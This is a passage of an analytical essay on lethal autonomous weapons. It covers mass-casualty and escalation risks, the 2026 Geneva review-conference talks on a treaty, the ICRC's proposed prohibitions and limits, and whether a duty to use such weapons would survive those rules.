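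Russell worries mainly that autonomous weapons will become cheap weapons of mass destruction, whoever uses them. A pilot can steer only one small drone at a time, so a force with ten pilots can attack about ten targets at once, however many drones it owns. Autonomy removes that limit. He imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range. He estimates that a shipping container could hold a million of them. The owner could program them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or the members of one ethnic group. Unlike a nuclear weapon, they would leave the buildings standing.

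He calls this scenario speculative. At $500 each, a million such drones would cost $500 million, which many governments but almost no armed groups could afford. But a thousand would cost $500,000 and be enough for a massacre. One government's refusal would do little to prevent this if other governments kept making the weapons, because armed groups could capture, buy or copy them. A treaty that stopped mass production would do more, although it couldn't remove cheap computers and recognition software from the market.

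Another worry is that governments will go to war more readily if machines do the fighting. Some hope robots would mostly destroy each other and spare people. Russell replies that if a battle between robots could settle a war, so could a game of tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one or both sides can no longer bear the death and destruction. If he is right, an army that has lost its robots but still wants to fight will send people.

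Speed creates a further danger. Two navies might have unmanned boats in the same strait, each programmed to return fire within a second. If one boat mistook a distress flare for a missile launch and fired, each side could lose a dozen boats within a minute, and the admirals would learn of the battle only after it ended. A workshop report from the Red Cross and Red Crescent Conference (2022) warns of unintended escalation that happens too quickly for people to intervene.

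Supporters can reply that precise weapons kill fewer bystanders and that well-armed countries get invaded less often. A government that loses only a machine may also find it easier to back down. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead with the strike if a crew had died.

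The evidence is limited and mixed. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games with national security professionals and found that they escalated less after losing a drone than after losing an aircraft with people in it. But in a RAND war game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The RAND researchers also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, perhaps because a government that risks its own people looks more committed. This counts against Stephens and Boyle, but the games had few players, and Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote human pilots.

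Real wars don't settle the matter either. Drones have made Russian advances in Ukraine very costly, but Ukraine built most of them after the invasion, so their success shows that drones can help stop an invasion, not that they would have deterred it. As for precision, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) observes that people who promote new weapons often call them more humane, but that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation. Those wars might have been even worse with cruder weapons, but better aim has plainly not been enough to protect civilians.

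### What happened in Geneva

Governments had a chance to start refusing together in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a summary of reporting by the Guardian, says the seven wanted a treaty within a year, while the United States suggested five years.

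The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument, and will then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reported. But the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn described the result as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

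Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. It also lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were not acting in good faith, whereas the Americans were at least looking for a text everyone could accept. Much of this comes from unnamed participants, and campaigners complained that they and other observers had been kept out of many discussions. But it is consistent with what Human Rights Watch said in 2021, when it blamed the same three countries and India for blocking negotiations.

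The positions of several other countries are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, another summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that European and NATO countries, Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. It also says that Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, all NATO members, opposed a binding law, as did Japan and South Korea. Perhaps some governments would accept a protocol eventually but didn't want to commit to one yet.

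A large majority of states want some kind of agreement. Anews reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states backed a non-binding resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. According to the ICRC, they called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts 164 states that supported an earlier resolution, also non-binding, which only stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise. The number of states in support has barely changed, but they are now asking for negotiations.

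The willing countries could write a treaty somewhere else, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would avoid a Russian veto, but it wouldn't bind Russia. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined. Although more than 150 countries had joined the treaty, these five were still in the same position as South in the example of the two neighbours, after North had deployed.

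A treaty can influence the great powers even if they do not join it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991. In 2024, however, it sent some to Ukraine.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC proposes two prohibitions on autonomous weapons, with restrictions on all those not banned. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* sets out possible wording.

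One prohibition covers unpredictable weapons. The user must be able to understand, predict and explain what will make the weapon attack, and to predict and limit the effects. A weapon that goes on learning after launch would fail this test, because its behaviour might change in ways the user could not foresee. For other weapons, much depends on what "explain" means. The people who train a vision program usually can't say exactly why it labelled a shape as a tank, though they can measure how often it gets tanks right under given conditions. A well-tested program might therefore pass if error rates were enough, but much of today's recognition software would be banned if the treaty required a full explanation.

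The other prohibition would bar anyone from making, keeping, selling or using anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that a person sets off by being near or touching them, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC points to the difficulty of judging people in advance, and also argues that killing by a machine process undermines the victim's dignity and the attacker's agency.

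The prohibition depends on what the weapon searches for, not on who dies. A munition that searches for tanks will usually kill the crew, but its target profile represents a tank, so it wouldn't count as anti-personnel. John Canning's machine that attacks weapons instead of the people carrying them is a harder case. If it grabbed a rifle from a soldier's hands, it would hardly be a weapon against persons. If it fired at anything shaped like a rifle, it would kill whoever held one, and an army could use it to evade the ban.

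All other autonomous weapons would face limits on where and for how long they operate and how many attacks they make. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships. In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC also proposes confining them to situations without civilians or civilian objects. It wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off. Where necessary, the weapons could instead have a mechanism that makes them destroy or disable themselves.

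Russell describes a more modest option that a group of supporters and opponents discussed in 2019. It would set a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons, which would rule out swarms of tiny weapons but let the great powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. A limit on size is easier to check than a limit on software, since an inspector can weigh a drone. Russell would prefer this limit to none, but he worries that manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons, and that governments would have accepted machines deciding whom to kill.

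The ICRC wants governments to act before armies come to depend on these weapons, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. It may already be late, since a UN report that Russell cites says drones "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, though it didn't make clear whether the drones chose their own targets or killed anyone. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly.

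### How much of the duty would survive

The table applies the ICRC's proposal to some of the main cases.

| Weapon or software | Under the proposal | Could there still be a duty to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles, with no other aircraft nearby | Allowed under supervision | Yes |
| Munition that hunts tanks where no civilians are present | Allowed within limits | Yes, if it works |
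| Drone that keeps chasing a vehicle its pilot chose | Not covered | Yes |
| Software that checks or vetoes a soldier's choice of target | Not covered | Yes |
| Drone that hunts tanks in an inhabited town | Prohibited there | No, unless governments change the treaty |
| Drone that chooses which people to attack | Prohibited | No, unless governments change the treaty |

The argument on behalf of soldiers would mostly still hold, since machines could replace them in naval battles and against tanks in empty country. Much of the argument from deterrence would hold too, because an invading army needs ships, armoured vehicles and air defences, and a defender could prepare autonomous weapons against all of these. But the defender would still need people to choose targets when the invaders came on foot or on motorcycles, as Russian assault troops often do in Ukraine.

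Of the arguments for autonomous weapons, the proposal would most weaken the one about protecting civilians. Air defence would still protect people in cities, but Arkin hoped that machines would spare civilians on the battlefield by telling them from fighters. The proposal would keep autonomous weapons out of the places where that ability could save anyone. On present evidence little would be lost, because nobody has shown that a machine can reliably tell civilians from fighters, and a person usually has time to check.

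The treaty would do more harm if the machines improved. Suppose that in 2040 a drone makes half as many wrongful attacks on people as the best crew using the best software. Under the treaty, crews would then kill some civilians whom the drone would have spared. The treaty could still be right if lifting it would also give cheap anti-personnel swarms to governments and armed groups that would use them for massacres. The ban on chemical weapons similarly forbids armies to use tear gas as a weapon in battle, even though police may use it on crowds and it might sometimes let soldiers clear a building without killing anyone inside. Governments gave up that option partly because troops under a gas attack can't easily tell which gas it is.

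A commander in 2040 would therefore not be wrong to keep to the treaty and leave the drone in its crate, although she might have good reason to ask her government to seek an exception. Her case would be much stronger if her enemy had never signed the treaty and was already using such drones.
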